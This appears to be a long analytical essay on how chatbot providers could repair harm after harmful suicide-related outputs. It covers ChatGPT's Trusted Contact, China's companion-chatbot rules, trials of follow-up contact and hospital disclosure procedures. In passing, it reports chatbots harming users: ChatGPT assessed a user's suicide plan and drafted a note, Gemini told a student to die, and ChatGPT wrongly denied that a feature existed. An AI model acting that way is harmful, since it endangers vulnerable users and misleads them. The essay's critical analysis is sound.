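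But closing the chat can leave a person alone in a crisis, and they may feel that even a machine has rejected them. Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end abusive conversations but told it not to do so when a user seems to want to hurt themselves, according to *Claude AI will end ‘persistently harmful or abusive user interactions’*. Closing a chat may also achieve little. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations* explains that the user can start another chat at once, or edit an earlier message and try again. In an app with saved memory, the harmful claim could carry over into the new chat.

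The provider can avoid much of this dilemma by keeping the chat open and replacing the model. OpenAI already moves sensitive conversations from some models to safer ones. After a harmful output, the new model could start from a short account of what went wrong instead of the full chat history, and its first message would be the correction. A companion app would have to end the role play at the same time. Moore and colleagues also suggest having crisis responders join the chat, so that the user could reach a person without making a phone call.

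Some providers have no better model to switch to. If their only model recovers as rarely as Claude Opus 4.1 did, letting it continue is worse than stopping it. The app should instead show a correction that a person wrote in advance, with local crisis contacts and a way to reach the company's staff. It should keep that message on the screen and leave the old conversation readable so the user can show it to someone.

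## Alerting another person: ChatGPT's Trusted Contact and China's rules

A user may still be alone with a chatbot even if it corrects itself well, so OpenAI and the Chinese government have both tried to involve another person. Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to name someone OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be at risk of suicide. Parental controls already let parents receive similar alerts about teenagers. Since July, China has required companion chatbot companies to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger.

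### From nomination to alert

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets a user nominate one adult, such as a friend, relative or carer, in the settings. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the user must give the contact's email address and should ideally add a phone number. The contact then receives an invitation, and the feature stays off unless they accept it within a week. It works only on personal accounts, not on those provided by an employer or university.

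Once the contact has accepted, software monitors the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious danger. If it finds any, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may alert their contact, encourages them to reach out to the contact first, and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the chat, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. The message says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in with the user, but includes nothing from the chat.

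The message links to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*, which suggests finding a private moment, asking plainly about suicide, and avoiding guilt or judgement. It tells the contact to call the emergency services if the danger seems immediate. OpenAI also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe, which is kind and probably necessary for people to accept the role.

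Warning the user first is a good design choice because it gives them a chance to tell their contact in their own words. OpenAI also promises that no reviewer will read the conversation unless the user has received this warning. However, users can remove their contact at any time, and OpenAI does not explain whether doing so during the review stops the alert. Some people would want to be able to cancel, but others set up the feature because they don't trust the decisions they make in a crisis, so OpenAI could ask users which they prefer when they sign up.

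Adam Raine's parents say human review was missing in his case. But for adults at risk of suicide, OpenAI describes such a review only as a step towards alerting a contact the user has nominated. A user with nobody to nominate is probably in more danger than most, and a reviewer could still write to them directly.

### NPR's search for the feature

Few users may know that Trusted Contact exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee looked at how ChatGPT introduces it. Chatterjee already used ChatGPT but had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had Chatterjee's editor or several other users. When a colleague, Megan Lim, opened a new account, the app asked Lim to choose a voice but did not suggest choosing a contact. Lim then asked about the feature by name, and ChatGPT replied that it wasn't seeing one and that Lim might be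 thinking of another app. It corrected itself only when Chatterjee insisted.

Lim was talking to ChatGPT aloud, and OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that Trusted Contact does not yet work in voice conversations. That may explain the wrong answer, but a user who asked for the feature would still have been left believing it didn't exist.

Raila said the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Raila also said that ChatGPT "may" tell someone who types about suicidal thoughts to set up the feature. That could be too late to help that night, because the contact still has to see and accept the invitation. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that the company would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. OpenAI could do this on the screens where it already asks new users to pick a voice.

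The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs the suicide prevention non-profit Now Matters Now, found Trusted Contact simple to set up but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. Earlier in 2026, her team held focus groups with people from its peer support groups, whose members have suicidal thoughts or have survived attempts. The participants wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. This is encouraging, but people who attend support groups may be more willing than other users to involve someone else.

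Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant to name a contact. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and naming a contact means asking for a favour. The feature may therefore reach many people who would have called a friend anyway and miss those who wouldn't. OpenAI could show whether this is happening by publishing how many users have an active contact, and how many of the users it considers at serious risk have one.

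### What the contact does not learn

The alert depends on what the user says. OpenAI's sample message tells the contact that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". The message does not mention ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI does not describe a version that would.

If Viktoria had named her mother, Svitlana, as her Trusted Contact, Svitlana might have learned much sooner that her daughter was in danger. But she would not have learned that ChatGPT had assessed Viktoria's plan and drafted a suicide note. Without knowing this, she would have had good reason to be grateful to OpenAI for the alert, and might even have encouraged Viktoria to keep talking to the chatbot.

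OpenAI's advice to contacts has the same gap. It suggests many questions about feelings, safety and sources of support, but none about the chatbot. A contact who knew that ChatGPT had encouraged suicide could ask whether the user wanted to show them the messages. They could also dispute what ChatGPT had said, such as a claim that nobody would miss the user, and help the user explain it to a doctor.

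OpenAI is right to withhold the transcript, because people tell a chatbot things they would never tell the friend they nominated. But a statement that ChatGPT gave harmful replies reveals little more about the user than the alert already does. The reviewer has the conversation open anyway and could check both sides of it. If ChatGPT had encouraged or assisted suicide, the company could tell the user first, with a correction and an apology, and then add a sentence to the alert:

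> Some of ChatGPT's replies in this conversation were wrong and may have made things worse.

Users could choose when they nominate a contact whether to allow this sentence.

A trigger based on the user's words also misses people who receive a harmful message but wrote nothing alarming themselves. Vidhay Reddy was doing his homework when Gemini asked him to die. If ChatGPT sent a similar message to someone who was suicidal but hadn't said so, OpenAI would have no reason under Trusted Contact to alert anyone.

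### How often the software would be right

Suppose that 800 million people use a chatbot each week and that 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million, are at risk of suicide. If software flags 95% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it produces 1.14 million correct flags and about 8 million false ones, so only one flag in eight is right. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, about three in five are right. The number of users and the 0.15% follow OpenAI's estimates from October 2025, while the error rates are assumptions.

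| | 1% of the others wrongly flagged | 0.1% of the others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags a week | 1.14 million | 1.14 million |
| False flags a week | 7.99 million | 0.80 million |
| Share of flags that are right | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| Full-time reviewers needed, at ten minutes a flag | 38,000 | 8,100 |

Finding more of the people at risk hardly improves these proportions. If the software caught 99% of them instead of 95%, the share of correct flags in the first column would rise only to 12.9%. That share depends far more on how often the software wrongly flags the 798.8 million people who are not at risk.

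OpenAI's "small team" cannot be reading nearly this many conversations. At ten minutes each, a hundred full-time reviewers could read 24,000 a week, about 2% of the correct flags alone. Few users may have an active contact, or the software may pass on only the most alarming conversations and miss many people in danger. So a small number of alerts would be weak evidence that few people needed one.

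Human review makes the alerts more accurate. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the false ones, 72% of alerts would be right in the first case and 96% in the second. Real reviewers might do worse, because convincing fiction about suicide could fool both the software and a person. They would also need to work through the night and in many languages to meet a one-hour target.

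Even so, the first case would be bad for privacy. Employees would read the conversations of about 8 million people a week who were not at risk, and the company would send false alerts about 400,000 of them. If a user's sister receives a false alert, the user has to explain an intimate conversation to her, and she may still worry afterward. A provider therefore needs much better evidence for an alert than for a crisis referral. It also needs the user's consent in advance, which Trusted Contact obtains.

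Harmful replies are presumably much rarer than suicidal users, so searching for them produces even more false positives for each correct flag. Suppose that 12,000 of the 1.2 million people at risk receive a harmful reply in a given week, and that a second program scans the chatbot's replies, catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the other users. If it scans everyone's conversations, about one flag in 700 is correct. Scanning only the 9.1 million users whom the first program has flagged raises that to about one in nine and still finds 90% of the 12,000.

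This assumes that the two programs make mistakes independently, which may not be true. But it suggests that a provider can keep the cost of looking for people who need an apology manageable by starting with the users it has already identified as in danger.

### What the Chinese rules require

In late December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for chatbots that imitate people (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025). In April 2026, it and four other government bodies issued the final Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full final text into Japanese (シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026).

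The measures cover services that offer the Chinese public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of talking. They exclude customer service, work assistants and study aids that do not involve such interaction. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, concludes that the measures probably do not extend to providers outside China.

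Article 13 requires a provider to identify dangers to its users while protecting their privacy. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must promptly calm them and encourage them to seek help. If a user clearly shows that their life or health is in danger, for example because they intend to kill or injure themselves, the provider must help them and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact. The same duty applies when a user faces or has just suffered a serious financial loss, a provision presumably aimed at fraud.

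| | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, in force July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must supply a guardian or emergency contact | Minors and elderly users | All users |
| When a user clearly intends suicide or self-injury | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts the guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts the guardian or emergency contact |
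| Reporting to the authorities a user who presents a major safety risk | Required | Not required |
| Chat history | Users can delete it | Users can copy or delete it |
| Fines under the rules themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The draft required providers to contact someone whenever a user clearly intended suicide, but it did not require most adults to name a contact. The final text's change to emergency contacts makes the duty workable for adults too, but it also means providers will collect a friend's or relative's details from millions of users who will never be in danger.

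The draft's most striking requirement was that a person take over the conversation. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions*, called this "logistically complicated" and cited the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation that seemed private could make matters worse. His objection is persuasive, at least when the person arrives unannounced, because someone who has just told an AI companion about a suicidal plan may feel betrayed if an employee starts typing in its place.

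But the final text also drops any explicit requirement that a person review the conversation. A provider could apparently alert a user's mother automatically, without anyone checking whether the danger was real. A reviewer who read the conversation without joining it would avoid Daum's problem and still catch many false positives. OpenAI's voluntary procedure is better than the Chinese law in this respect, because a trained person reviews every alert before OpenAI sends it.

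Lawyers may also disagree about how strict the duty is. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese firm Han Kun, says that providers must contact the guardian or emergency contact "when necessary". Article 13 contains no such condition once the user's life is clearly in danger, and Latham & Watkins read it as a plain duty. The softer reading would give a provider more freedom to hold back when a call might do harm, but also an excuse for doing nothing.

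In other ways, the Chinese rules come closer to repair than Trusted Contact does. Article 8 forbids providers to generate content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-injury, so any such output from a companion chatbot is itself a breach. Article 21 requires providers to set a deadline for answering complaints and to tell people the outcome. OpenAI never told Viktoria's family the outcome of their complaint.

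The duty to contact someone still depends on the user's state, as it does at OpenAI. No article requires the provider to tell the user or the contact that the chatbot's replies were harmful. The fines are small, at 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about US$15,000 to US$30,000) for a breach that endangers someone's life and has harmful consequences. The authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service if it refuses to correct a problem or the breach is serious, and a large company would fear such an order far more than a fine.

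ByteDance and Alibaba avoided part of the problem by no longer offering user-created companions on Doubao and Qwen. Yicai Global's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reports that both companies blamed uncertainty about the new rules. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, millions of users had built relationships with these characters, and the companies gave them ten days' notice. Such a sudden loss could distress them, as Replika's changes distressed its users.

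### Unsafe homes, silence and the police

Alerts can do harm when the contact is part of the danger. A teenager may be suicidal because a parent beats them, or a woman because of her husband. Trusted Contact handles this well for adults because they choose whom to name and can name nobody. It protects them less well from a controlling partner who insists on being the contact. OpenAI notifies contacts who are removed, so the partner would find out. OpenAI could let users switch off alerts without the contact being told. A reviewer should also hold back an alert if the conversation suggests that the contact is hurting the user, and look for another way to help.

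The Chinese rules give users less protection from an unsafe contact, because everyone has to name a contact. This can be a guardian or an emergency contact, so a child might be able to name an aunt or a teacher, but the rules do not specify who chooses. They also make no exception for homes where an alert would put the user in more danger. Regulators could fix this by letting the provider contact a child protection service or a crisis organisation instead.

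People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they know it could alert someone else. More than a fifth of the minors in a 2025 Chinese survey said they wanted to talk only to AI, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). These are the users a regulator would most like to connect with a person, but they may also be the quickest to hide their thoughts if the app could contact someone. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, calls the balance between users' autonomy and their protection a key question for the Chinese rules in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026).

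This objection is much stronger against a compulsory system than a voluntary one. Someone who dislikes Trusted Contact can leave it off and talk to ChatGPT as before, whereas a Chinese user who wants to keep a secret has to invent a contact or find another chatbot. Even in a voluntary system, the warning might end a conversation that was helping the user. OpenAI could test this by measuring how often users stop writing after the warning and asking some of them later whether it helped. If many stopped writing and few spoke to their contact, the company should change the wording or send the warning later.

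Some users may also fear that an alert will bring the police, although OpenAI had said that it was not referring self-harm cases to them. Trusted Contact alerts a friend, who can ring or visit the user before deciding whether to call anyone else. But the alert is the same short message whether the user has a plan for tonight or has had vague thoughts for years, so a nervous friend may call the emergency services to be safe. Users could agree in advance to let OpenAI include the reviewer's view of how urgent the danger is, which would reveal much less than a transcript.

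OpenAI's help page says it may share information related to trusted contacts with the authorities where the law requires it or safety makes it necessary. That wording is broad, and people should be able to learn before they sign up whether it could lead to the police coming to their home. China's final measures dropped the draft's requirement that providers notify the authorities about users who present a major safety risk. But the Ministry of Public Security is one of the five bodies behind the measures, and users may still doubt that their conversations will stay private.

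An alert can also fail because the contact may be asleep, on a plane, or no longer willing to help. OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* says that the support team can take up to a week to remove a contact who asks to be removed. OpenAI does not describe checking whether the contact got in touch, or writing to the user again. The company could ask the user the next day whether anyone had called, and try another way of helping if nobody had.

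## Follow-up after a suicidal crisis: what trials found

Hospitals have written to and phoned people after suicidal crises since about 1970, and researchers have run dozens of trials of this follow-up contact. None of the trials described here tested a message from a company whose chatbot had encouraged suicide, but they are still the best guide to whether a provider should check on a user after a harmful output. Several trials found fewer suicide attempts or deaths, and others found no difference. In one of the largest, more people harmed themselves in the group offered online help than in the group that got no offer.

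### Letters to people who had refused treatment

The idea comes from the psychiatrist Jerome Motto, whose team interviewed 3,005 people admitted to San Francisco psychiatric hospitals between 1969 and 1974 because they were depressed or suicidal. Of these, 843 refused further treatment or stopped it within a month of going home. The team randomly chose 389 of the 843 to receive letters and did not contact the other 454 (Motto and Bostrom, 2001, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*).

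The letters were very short. A typical one said "we hope things are going well for you", invited a reply and asked for nothing else. Each patient's letters were written by the researcher who had interviewed them in hospital for two to four hours. The researcher changed the wording every time and answered anything the patient had written back. Patients could receive 24 letters over five years, monthly at first and then less often.

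After two years, about 1.7% of the letter group had died by suicide, compared with 3.6% of the others. This famous result is fragile because it was statistically significant (p = 0.043) only on a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference only in the direction the researchers hoped for. The more common two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value, putting it above the usual 0.05 limit. Over five years the gap narrowed to 15 deaths (3.9%) in the letter group and 21 (4.6%) among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After 15 years the letter group had a slightly higher rate.

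About a quarter of the patients in the letter group wrote back warmly. One called the writer "the most persistent son of a bitch I've ever encountered" and concluded that the writer's interest must be sincere. Only 11 asked for the letters to stop. Some who were embarrassed at having refused care later asked the letter-writer to help them return to care.

### Safety plans and calls after an emergency visit

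Fleischmann and colleagues (2008), in *Effectiveness of brief intervention and contact for suicide attempters*, tested a fuller version for the World Health Organization. They enrolled 1,867 people who came to emergency units in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China after attempting suicide. About half received the usual care. The rest also had an hour's conversation about suicide and where to find help, then nine calls or visits over 18 months. By the end, 0.2% of those who received the extra support had died by suicide, compared with 2.2% of those who received only the usual care.

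A tenfold difference would be extraordinary for so little contact. *Repetition of suicide attempts*, on the same trial, found no difference in further attempts (7.6% with the extra contact and 7.5% without). About 170 participants (9%) did not complete the study, and the death rates imply only about 20 suicides in all, so a few deaths unknown to the researchers could change the result considerably.

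Two American studies added a safety plan, a short document in which people list, in their own words, their warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make their surroundings safer. Miller and colleagues (2017) ran the first, ED-SAFE, with 1,376 emergency patients who had recently thought about or attempted suicide. According to *Characteristics differentiating near-term multiple, distal multiple, and single suicide attempters*, eight hospitals began with usual care, then screened all patients for suicide risk, and finally added the intervention. In that last phase, patients filled in a safety plan on paper, and counsellors phoned them and a relative over the following year.

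With an emergency department intervention, about 20% fewer patients attempted suicide than under usual care, and the total number of attempts fell by about 30%, according to Psychiatric News' *Emergency Department Intervention May Reduce Suicide Attempts in At-Risk Patients* (2017). *Effectiveness of brief psychological interventions for suicidal presentations* puts the number needed to treat at 22, meaning one fewer patient attempted suicide for every 22 who got the intervention. Because the study's phases ran one after another, other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the reduction. The intervention also took a lot of staff time, and *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* describes it as hard to sustain without research support.

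Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied emergency departments for American veterans. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 1,186 patients at five departments received a safety plan and an average of 3.7 follow-up calls, while 454 at four others had usual care. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* reports that over six months the first group was about 45% less likely to engage in suicidal behaviour and about twice as likely to attend an outpatient appointment. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the hospitals may account for some of the gap.

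### Text messages and the combined evidence

Texts are closer to what a provider would send. Comtois and colleagues (2019) sent 11 short, caring texts over a year to about half of 658 American soldiers and Marines who had been suicidal. *One Size Does Not Fit All*, a review of suicide prevention, notes that those who got the texts were less likely to have any suicidal thoughts during the year and made fewer attempts. About 9% attempted suicide, compared with 15% of the others. But these were secondary results. The texts made no clear difference to the main outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance, such as whether people were still having suicidal thoughts at the end of the year.

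*Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 trials in adults who had attempted suicide. Across the 23 trials that counted further attempts, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with a brief intervention or contact (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.54 to 0.95). If 15 in 100 people would otherwise have attempted suicide again, about 11 in 100 would do so with the intervention or contact. The effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant after a correction for missing, unfavourable trials, though Homan and colleagues consider the correction unreliable here.

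This average covers very different kinds of help. Many of the trials tested several sessions of therapy, and Homan and colleagues give no separate estimate for letters, calls and texts alone. Only one trial used digital technology. Very large effects found in small trials have also been hard to repeat. A programme called ASSIP, which combines a few therapy sessions with later letters, cut the risk of another attempt by 83% in its first trial, but Homan and colleagues list two later trials in which it did not work.

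*Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design to examine suicide outcomes* (2026) describes a lower risk of attempts as the most consistent finding in four decades of research on caring messages. Researchers don't know why contact helps when it does. The usual theory is that the messages make people feel more connected to others, but the evidence for that is still limited. A provider therefore can't be sure which features of the messages it has to copy.

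### When an offer of help preceded more self-harm

Homan and colleagues left out trials of people who had suicidal thoughts but had not attempted suicide. That excludes the most worrying trial, *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022). Simon's team used routine questionnaires at four American health systems to find 18,882 outpatients who had thought about death or self-harm on most days of the previous two weeks, then randomly assigned them to usual care or an offer of one of two programmes.

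Patients in both programmes first received an online message that expressed concern, described the help on offer and told them they could decline. In the care management programme, staff regularly asked patients about suicide, mainly through online messages, and encouraged them to get suitable treatment. The skills programme used videos to teach four techniques from dialectical behaviour therapy, an established treatment for people who repeatedly harm themselves. These included paced breathing and doing the opposite of what an emotion makes a person want to do. Coaches sent messages encouraging patients to practise.

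| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Took part at all | | 31% | 39% |
| Still taking part after nine months | | 17% | 2% |
| Harmed themselves within 18 months | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Risk compared with usual care (97.5% interval) | | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

Patients offered skills training had about a 29% higher risk of self-harm, or eight extra people in every thousand. This could be chance, because the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. Patients in touch with a coach may also have become more willing to go to hospital or to admit that an injury was deliberate, so more of their self-harm was recorded. Simon and Shortreed tested this second explanation by counting only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, which is harder to hide. The increase was about as large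 (34%) but no longer statistically significant. When they added suspicious injuries that nobody had confirmed as self-harm, the increase fell to 17%. Better recording may therefore explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it.

The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour* reports the researchers' suggestion that such limited help may have disappointed some patients and left them less hopeful than before. The pattern of participation fits this. NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that risk in both programmes was highest among people who started and gave up within three months, and lowest among those who declined outright. Figures in Simon and Shortreed's 2021 presentation, *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal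 ideation*, imply that about 26% of the skills group gave up this early, compared with 5% of the care management group. But people may have given up because they were already getting worse, and those who declined may have been feeling better.

In an editorial, the psychologist Barbara Stanley and the psychiatrist Lisa Dixon argued that the programmes may have failed because of how the health systems delivered them, rather than because of the therapies behind them (Psychiatric News, *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds*, 2022). They also thought the study was too small to detect effects on self-harm, in a passage Gratzer quotes in a newsletter on psychiatric research. A small sample can easily hide a benefit, but it is a poor explanation for a significant increase in harm.

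Discouragement seems the most likely explanation, but the trial can't prove it. Simon told the Collaboratory that without real-time feedback "there's no way to know how that message is being received". Simon also said a team should stop contacting a patient who finds the contact unhelpful.

A smaller British trial had a similarly worrying result. Kapur and colleagues (2013) gave people who had harmed themselves a leaflet, phone calls and letters. *Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations* reports significantly more self-harm among them than among people receiving usual care. (Homan and colleagues' table marks the same trial as effective, apparently by mistake.) Kapur and colleagues suggested that the contact may have made people more willing to go to hospital, where their self-harm would be counted.

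The trial by Simon and colleagues is one of dozens, but it is especially relevant to AI providers. Chatbot users who write about suicide are more like its patients than like people in an emergency department. Most have had suicidal thoughts but no recent attempt, they haven't asked anyone to contact them, and the help would arrive as a message on a screen.

### Crisis lines and asking about suicide

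Providers most often offer a helpline number, but the evidence on what helplines achieve is thin. *Targeting Psychological Pain After a Suicide Attempt* cites studies of crisis lines that found immediate falls in psychological pain, suicidal thoughts and hopelessness. But people tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have soon felt better anyway, and researchers cannot ethically turn callers away to measure how many. *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services*, an older review, reports fewer repeat attempts with crisis lines, but groups them with counselling lines and case management. This evidence is enough to justify giving users a helpline number, but not to justify making it the only crisis help they get.

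The evidence suggests that asking people about suicide does not plant the idea, though a company may also worry that it will. Gould and colleagues (2005) gave more than 2,000 American high school students a survey either with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, the students who had answered those questions were no more distressed or suicidal than the rest, and this was also true of students with depression or a past attempt. The trial by Simon and colleagues adds some evidence about repeated asking. Staff asked patients in the care management group structured questions about suicide at every contact for up to a year, and the group showed no clear rise in self-harm, although the confidence interval is wide enough to include a moderate one.

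A follow-up message can therefore ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide. But someone must read the answer, because a person who types "yes" and gets no reply may conclude that nobody cares.

### When the sender caused the harm

Motto's patients heard from someone who had listened to them for hours, while a user emailed by a chatbot company usually hears from a stranger at the company whose product has just hurt them. Simon's *SPOT*, a presentation on planning the team's trial, lists the "acceptability of outreach from a 'stranger' care manager" among the things nobody knew beforehand. In the trial, 44% of the care management group never answered three rounds of invitations and 22% declined. Those invitations came from the patients' own health system, which they presumably trusted more than most people trust a software company.

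However, unlike the health system, the company has a specific reason to write, which is to admit that a particular reply was wrong. Without such a reason, an unexpected message asking how someone is may seem intrusive. The company could also pay a crisis organisation to make any later calls. Many users would probably rather talk to the organisation's staff than to the company's, but the company should ask users before passing on their details.

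Whether the company should get consent first is a harder question. If it contacted only users who had opted in, it would miss people like Motto's patients, who had refused treatment but seldom objected to letters. But a message about a private conversation reveals that someone at the company has read it. A reasonable compromise is to send the correction without asking, because the user may be acting on dangerous advice. The message should say when the company will write again and let the user stop further messages with one click.

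*Toward mHealth Brief Contact Interventions in Suicide Prevention* notes that most repeat attempts happen within a month of leaving hospital, so the early weeks matter most. Nobody has measured the equivalent period after a harmful chatbot output, but a company that takes a month to review a conversation will probably write to the user too late to help with the immediate danger.

Software can schedule and draft the messages, but a named employee should check them and read the replies. The letters in San Francisco were personal because their writers answered what patients had said. An automatic "just checking in" would be a poor substitute for such letters, especially from a company whose automatic replies caused the harm. The cost of staffing is manageable. If 1,000 users a week received a harmful output and the company sent each of them seven messages, at ten minutes per message, it would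 need about 29 full-time staff, plus more for replies and calls.

A check-in could also draw the person back to the app. Companies already send friendly messages to win back customers. A user who deleted the app after it encouraged them to die may have made the most sensible choice. The correction can still go in the chat, with a copy by email in case the user has left. Later messages should come by email, text or phone and shouldn't link to the chatbot. The company should stop sending this user advertising and reminders to come back. It should also avoid mentioning suicide in the subject line, since other people may see the user's screen.

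### A cautious schedule

No trial has tested the following schedule. It uses the frequent early contact and undemanding tone of Motto's letters, but ends much sooner than they did because of the results of the trial by Simon and colleagues.

| When | What the provider sends | When to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The day a reviewer confirms the harmful output | A correction, an apology, crisis contacts and the offer of a call with a trained person | If nobody was in danger, the correction is enough |
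| Two or three days later | A short message from a named employee, asking how the person is and whether they are thinking about suicide | If they have asked for no more messages |
| Two weeks later | A friendly note that asks for nothing | If they have said the contact is unwelcome or makes them feel worse |
| One month later | Another note, with an address where they can always reach someone | If they have not answered anything, this is the last message |
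| Two, three and four months later | A monthly note, the last of which explains that it is the last | If they have not said they want these |

If a reply suggests immediate danger, a trained person should phone the user that day instead of following the schedule. The company shouldn't add breathing exercises, videos or courses, because the clearest warning in the evidence is about these, even though they look helpful and are cheap to send. A clinician or crisis worker can make a safety plan with a user who wants one.

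Stopping after a month without a reply has a drawback. Motto's team kept writing to patients who never replied, and some of them may have valued the letters. But a company that has harmed someone has less right to expect their patience than a hospital does, and it can't tell whether a person who doesn't reply is comforted, indifferent or distressed.

### How a provider could test it

Every affected user should get the correction, the apology and the offer of crisis help, because withholding those for an experiment would be wrong. The company could test the later messages by sending them to a random half of the users and giving the other half only an address where they can reach a person.

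*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the plan for the trial by Simon and colleagues, describes a design that AI companies could follow. The team randomly assigned everyone who qualified and did not contact the usual-care group, so the trial was not limited to the kind of people who volunteer for research. But a company that secretly experimented on users it had already harmed would deserve condemnation. AI companies should announce publicly that they run such trials, let users opt out, have an independent ethics committee approve the plan, and have university researchers analyse the results.

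A few hundred users would be enough for a first study. Researchers could learn how many read the messages, asked to stop receiving them, spoke to a trained person or felt worse afterwards. They should also record how many went back to the chatbot, and treat an increase as a possible harm. Simon and Shortreed later wondered whether they had skipped this stage by going straight from small trials of motivated patients to a trial of thousands of people who had not asked for help.

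A trial that measured self-harm itself would have to be much larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the self-harm rate from 4% to 3%, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group, so several companies might have to pool their cases. They would also need medical and death records, because a provider can't tell whether a user who stops writing has recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. Simon and Shortreed reject surveys as a substitute, presumably because people who got the messages might be more or less willing to answer. Users would have to agree to let the researchers link their accounts to their records, and those who agree may differ from those who don't.

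An independent safety board should be able to stop the trial, and it needs figures on everyone in both groups. In the trial by Simon and colleagues, an ethics board had ruled that interim checks must leave out patients who actively refused a programme. Those patients had the lowest risk, so leaving them out made the programmes look more dangerous than they were. Near the end of recruitment, the figures crossed the warning threshold, then dropped below it when the analysts included those patients again, but the final results still showed the increase in the skills group.

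Grateful replies don't show whether a programme increases or reduces self-harm, so a comparison group is still needed. Without one, the skills programme's staff could have received hundreds of thank-you messages and still not noticed that eight extra people in a thousand were harming themselves.

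## How hospitals tell patients about harm they caused

Hospitals often have to face patients they have hurt, unlike the people who sent the letters and texts in the trials of follow-up contact. Over the past 25 years, many hospitals have developed a procedure for the hours and months after the harm.

Hospitals' older habit was to "deny and defend". *Communication and Optimal Resolution (CANDOR)*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes this as telling patients little and avoiding any admission of fault. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began requiring them to tell patients about unexpected outcomes, according to *The power and pain of words*. Some hospitals went further and set up communication-and-resolution programmes, in which they disclose and explain harm, apologise, and offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. By 2018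 more than 200 American healthcare organisations were trying such a programme, according to an estimate in Fierce Healthcare's *Study*.

### The CANDOR procedure

AHRQ published its own version, the *Communication and Optimal Resolution (CANDOR) Toolkit*, in 2016, and reports that 14 hospitals in three health systems tested it. The procedure begins when a patient suffers unexpected physical, emotional or financial harm, even if staff don't yet know the cause. Near misses, where something went wrong but nobody was hurt, don't trigger it.

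AHRQ's *Module 1* sets out the timetable, which runs from the moment someone identifies the harm.

| When | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes | Calls in a response team, which makes sure the patient is stable and safe, starts gathering facts, and supports the patient, the family and the staff involved |
| After about an hour | Tells the patient or family that something may have gone wrong |
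| Within 72 hours | Begins interviewing staff and reviewing records, stops the patient's bill, and tells its insurer |
| Within 30 to 45 business days | Works out the causes and whether the care met the accepted standard |
| After that | Shares its findings and plans, and discusses compensation where appropriate |

AHRQ's *Implementation Guide for the CANDOR Process* counts calendar days instead of business days, which would cut the wait for findings by about two weeks. The toolkit draws on expert advice and experience from earlier projects, so the one-hour limit is a sensible target rather than an experimental result.

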